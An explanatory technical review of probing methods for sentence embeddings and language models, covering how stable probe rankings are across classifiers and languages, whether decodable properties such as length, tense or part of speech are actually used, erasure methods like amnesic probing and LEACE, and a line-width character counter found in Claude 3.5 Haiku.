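The ranking of encoders might still be reliable even if no single score can be taken at face value. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, checked this with seven encoders, including averaged word vectors, a random LSTM, InferSent and BERT. They used nine English tests, including length, word content and bigram shift. For each test they trained four kinds of classifier (logistic regression, a network with a hidden layer, a random forest and naive Bayes) at six training set sizes, from 2,000 to 100,000 examples.

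When only the amount of data changed, the rankings mostly agreed. The average rank correlation between two training sizes was about 0.8 for every classifier except naive Bayes, which had 0.63. The lowest correlation between any two sizes was around 0.5 for the other three classifiers and 0.17 for naive Bayes.

Changing the classifier mattered more. Logistic regression and the neural network gave fairly similar results, with an average correlation of 0.79 between their scores for the seven encoders. Each correlated at about 0.64 with the random forest and only about 0.2 with naive Bayes. Someone who used naive Bayes could therefore have reached quite different conclusions about which encoder is best.

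These averages are rough because Eger and colleagues counted a correlation as zero if its p-value was above 0.2. With only seven encoders, this means that even moderate correlations, those weaker than about 0.55, count as zero.

Eger and colleagues also found that results from 100,000 examples, the standard size since Conneau and colleagues introduced their tests, agreed less with results from other sizes than those from 10,000 or 20,000 did. This is weaker evidence against the standard size than it looks, because the largest and smallest sizes are naturally furthest from the rest, and results from 2,000 examples also agreed poorly with the others. Eger and colleagues warn that a stable setting is not necessarily correct.

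They then took their most stable setting, logistic regression with about 10,000 examples, and repeated the tests in Turkish, Russian and Georgian. The English results mostly did not carry over. For many tests, the encoders' scores in English had no significant correlation with their scores in the other languages. Only the bigram shift test had positive correlations between all pairs of languages. The results in Turkish, Russian and Georgian agreed better with one another than with those in English, which has a more fixed word order and far fewer word endings.

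The link between probing scores and performance on practical tasks also changed. Length scores correlated positively with practical performance only in English and negatively only in Georgian. Most of these correlations were negative in the 2018 study, which was also in English, so the relationship varies even within one language.

Some of the differences may come from the data and training rather than from the languages themselves. Eger and colleagues had to train InferSent on machine-translated sentence pairs, and they reduced the word-content test from 1,000 words to 30. In Georgian, the most common answer on that test had four times as many examples as the least common. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska had earlier compared English and Polish and found that the results mostly agreed. They took their sentences from a collection of translations, so the content was the same in both languages,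 and they used equal amounts of data for each. But they left out bigram shift because word order may matter less in Polish.

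## Does a model use what a probe can read?

A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from an embedding, but not that the encoder's training required the property or that any later computation relies on it. Sentence length illustrates how one of these three claims can be true without the others.

Length is decodable from averaged word vectors, for example, although nobody trained the average to record it. The information is a by-product of averaging.

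Learning to translate does require a model to track length. Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016), in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, studied LSTM systems in which the decoder gets only a fixed-size vector and must still stop at the right point. They first trained a four-unit network to copy strings of a's and b's. One unit's value fell by about 1 for each letter the encoder read, reaching roughly −7 after seven letters, and rose by about 1 for each letter the decoder wrote. The decoder ended the string when this value returned to zero. After training on strings of up to nine letters, the network always got the length right on new strings of up to 14, though it occasionally confused an a with a b. In a full-size English–French system, no single unit counted perfectly, but a weighted sum of the 1,000 units in the first layer predicted the number of words read so far with an R² of 0.99,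 where 1 is perfect.

The small network's decoder very probably relies on that counter, but Shi and colleagues only observed the counter. Showing reliance requires changing the length information and checking whether the output changes. Liu and Shu came close to this when they truncated comments and found that the average cosine changed, which suggests that a similarity score can depend on length whether or not the encoder needed length information in training.

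### Properties that training had no use for

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether an encoder records a property that can't help with its training task. The task was inference between two sentences, as in the training of InferSent. From about 393,000 labelled sentence pairs, they kept only those in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help decide the answer. They made similar sets with only singular subjects and only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on random samples of the full collection, matched in size.

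They then ran three of the 2018 probing tests, on which guessing is right 50% of the time. "Varied" means the encoder's training data contained both values of the property, and "constant" means it contained only one.

| Encoder | Tense, varied | Tense, constant | Subject number, varied | Subject number, constant | Object number, varied | Object number, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
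| LSTM, mean pooling | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| LSTM, max pooling | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Holding a property constant made almost no difference to how well the probes could predict it. The control is imperfect because a parser sorted the sentences, and its tense labels matched those of the 2018 tests only 89% of the time. The data must therefore have included some present-tense sentences by mistake. But a few sorting errors probably could not have taught the encoders as much about tense as normal data does.

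A more likely source is the word vectors. The encoders started with pretrained GloVe vectors, which already differ between "walks" and "walked". When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on the full collection, the tense score fell from 83.7% to 60.1% for summed word vectors and from 78.3% to 62.9% for the LSTM with max pooling. Most of the information about tense seems to come from the text used to train the word vectors, though the encoders with random starting vectors were also worse at inference, so they may have been worse in general. Even with these encoders, the probes stayed above 60%, and holding the property constant still changed their scores by less than 2 points.

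Real sentences have many features that go along with tense, so Ravichander and colleagues also designed an artificial task where they controlled everything. It amounts to a word-content test with a single word, the letter c:

1. They generated pairs of random strings of a's and b's, up to 30 letters long. The encoder's training task was to help a classifier decide whether both strings begin with the same letter.
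2. They inserted a c into half of the strings, chosen at random, anywhere after the first letter. The c is pure noise, since it has nothing to do with the right answer.
3. They trained an LSTM encoder on 20,000 such pairs, and the classifier got every answer right.
4. They froze the encoder and trained a probe, on other strings, to tell whether a string contained a c.

The probe was right 90.3% of the time, against a baseline of 50.2%, even though the property it tested for was useless in training. In another version, Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c into both strings whenever the right answer was yes, so the c alone was enough to solve the task. The probe scored 100% on that version, only 9.7 points higher.

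This makes sense because training corrects the encoder for wrong answers about the first letter but doesn't penalise it for retaining other information. The c may have been decodable before training started, since random encoders do very well on word content. Probing the untrained network would show whether training added the information or just didn't remove it.

Encoders with 10 to 600 units solved the task about equally well, but the probe was less accurate on the smaller ones. Small encoders apparently have less room for information irrelevant to the task. Making the probe larger did not reliably improve its accuracy.

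Ravichander and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy can't show what information a model relies on. They suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, because a model can't rely on information that isn't there, though a weak probe may miss information that is. They still consider probes useful when someone builds something else on finished sentence embeddings, since it then matters only that the information is available, not why it is in the vector.

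Language models can also fail to use information that would have helped. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a model's final layer picked the right answer in 73.9% of the trials that the model got wrong, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

### Taking a property out of the vector

If a computation relies on a property, removing the property from its input should change the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to BERT's vectors for single words. They first trained a linear probe to predict a property such as part of speech. If w is one of the probe's weight vectors, scaled to a norm of 1, they replaced each word's vector x with

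x′ = x − (w·x)w

The dot product of w and x′ is zero for every word, so this weight vector can no longer be used to predict the property. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researchers repeated the step until linear probes did hardly better than always giving the most common answer. They then had BERT predict the word from what was left.

Any change to the vectors could harm the predictions, so they compared the result with that of removing an equal number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, which was easy because the input included the words. The table shows four of the six properties they tested.

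| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest answer | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part of speech greatly lowered BERT's accuracy, but removing phrase boundaries did not lower it, even though they were also clearly decodable. When the word was hidden and BERT had to guess it from context, removing part of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing phrase boundaries lowered it by only about 1 point. These results are for BERT's last layer. Removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers had more effect on predictions of hidden words, so BERT may use them in those layers.

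Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries alone shows that a good probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports something similar for individual features inside language models. Many features that a probe gave weight to had little influence on the model's behaviour, although some affected both the probe and the behaviour.

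### Damage and leftovers

Removing a property can also destroy other information. To remove grammatical relations, such as whether a word is a subject or an object, Elazar and colleagues had to take out 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors. They checked for this damage by giving the correct labels back to BERT's last step and retraining it. Performance should recover if only the property was missing. It did for part of speech, but it reached just 73.8% for grammatical relations.

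Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the experiments with the original removal method and two gentler ones. One of these, mean projection, calculates the average vector of each class and removes the direction that runs from that average to the average of all the other classes. It needs one direction per class, or 12 for the 12 parts of speech, while the original method removed 240. The figures are the percentage of words predicted correctly, which was 94.1% before removal.

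| Property | Original method | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With the original method, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property in two of the three cases, so the drops in those two cases are no evidence that BERT used the property. With mean projection, removing the property always did more harm than removing random directions. BERT seems to rely on part of speech, but removing the 12 tags lowered performance by only 7 points, compared with 32 in the original study.

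The other gentle method comes from *LEACE* (2023), which gives an exact condition for success. A linear classifier trained with any of the usual loss functions can do no better than a constant answer if, and only if, every class has the same average vector. The reason is that a linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average vector. If all the averages coincide, the best it can do is treat every vector alike. The method makes the averages equal with

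r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average of all vectors, W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all linear edits that equalise the averages, this one changes the vectors least.

Embeddings can still carry information about a property when their average is the same for every value of that property, however. If words are independent and random, as assumed earlier, averaged word vectors have the same expected value at every sentence length. LEACE would therefore leave them unchanged, and a probe with a hidden layer could still estimate length from their norm. With real sentences, the averages do give a linear classifier some information about length, but removing it would probably leave much of the norm's information intact. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that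 nonlinear classifiers can often recover a property after linear removal, and describes nonlinear removal as largely an open problem.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score with equal class averages can still succeed on a measure based on ranking, such as AUC. Suppose a linear score gives the members of one class −1, −1 and 2, and the members of the other 0, 0 and 0. Both classes average 0, but a random member of the second class has a two-thirds chance of outscoring a random member of the first.

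Training an encoder to hide a property can also appear to work when it hasn't. In their artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues trained the encoder against a classifier that was trained to detect the c. In one run, that classifier ended at 47.8%, no better than chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished vectors scored 95.3%. A deep network may also restore a removed property by itself. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal.

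Changing a property's value may work better than removing the property. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested both on sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". They tried to erase the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") from BERT's vector for the gap, or to change it from singular to plural. They then used separate probes to check whether the subject's number had changed as intended and whether the number of the other noun ("keys") had stayed the same.

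In the last layer, two removal methods scored only 0.30 and 0.33 out of 1 for changing the subject's number as intended. A replacement method that used the same classifiers as one of them scored 1.00, but preserved the other noun's number slightly less well (0.72, against 0.78). Canby and colleagues suggest that removal has a built-in problem. Every English subject is either singular or plural, so a vector with no number doesn't correspond to any sentence, and it's unclear how a probe should respond to it. Every sentence also has a length, so removing length raises the same problem. Canby and colleagues did not test mean projection or LEACE, and none of their methods was reliable at every layer.

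### A count that a language model relies on

The best evidence that a model uses something like length comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025. The paper examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. To break lines in the right places, the model has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits. Its input consists of tokens, which aren't labelled with their number of characters.

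A linear probe on Haiku's internal states after an early layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve that lay mostly within six dimensions rather than along a single direction.

They then intervened in two ways. Removing the directions that carry the count made Haiku's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, and had little effect elsewhere. General damage to the states would have harmed all kinds of predictions. In the other experiment, they replaced the count in a text where the line had reached 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", would have made it longer than 50. If μ₄₂ is the average state for a count of 42 and μ_c the average for another count c, the replacement is

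x′ = x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They made this change in three early layers, for the last two tokens, and set the second-to-last token's count slightly lower to keep the two counts consistent. Editing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether Haiku broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues also traced how later parts of the network use the count. Some attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, respond when the count is slightly below the line width. The model combines this estimate of the remaining space with the length of the next word. Some of the counting heads also respond to the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that list changes to code. As this account led the researchers to expect, inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length interfered with these heads and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.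 Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

Probing alone would have been much weaker evidence. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) probed for the same kind of count in openly available models and describes this evidence as correlational. The probe's R² was slightly higher for the smaller of two Pythia models than for the larger (0.74 against 0.72), but the smaller model predicted only 36% of the line breaks correctly, compared with 64% for the larger. The smaller model evidently had trouble using the count, even though a probe could decode it as well as in the larger model.

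*Length Representations in Large Language Models* (Moon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence for the length of a model's own output. The researchers had language models summarise sentences and trained probes to predict how many tokens of the summary a model had written so far. They then multiplied the most informative units in an early layer by various factors. Negative factors made the summaries longer, and positive ones made them shorter when the prompt specified the length in detail. Changing the least informative units had little effect.

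Haiku's count differs from the length information in a sentence embedding. It measures the characters in the current line and restarts after every line break, and the model has a separate state for each token instead of one vector for the whole text. Most importantly, Haiku has fixed later layers that were trained together with the count, so researchers can test whether those layers rely on it. An embedding is the encoder's final output, so whether anything uses its length information depends on what people do with the vector afterwards, and may differ between a search engine, a classifier and a decoder.

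Interventions can still test each of these uses. In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), embeddings of US congressional bill summaries and senators' tweets tended to cluster by source. After source information was linearly removed, the clusters mixed bills and tweets on the same topic more evenly, so the original clustering had relied on that information.

One could repeat the replacement experiment for length with an autoencoder. One would take the embedding of a 12-word sentence, subtract the average embedding of 12-word sentences, add the average embedding of 20-word sentences, and check whether the decoder writes a longer sentence. With averaged word vectors, one would have to rescale the norm instead.
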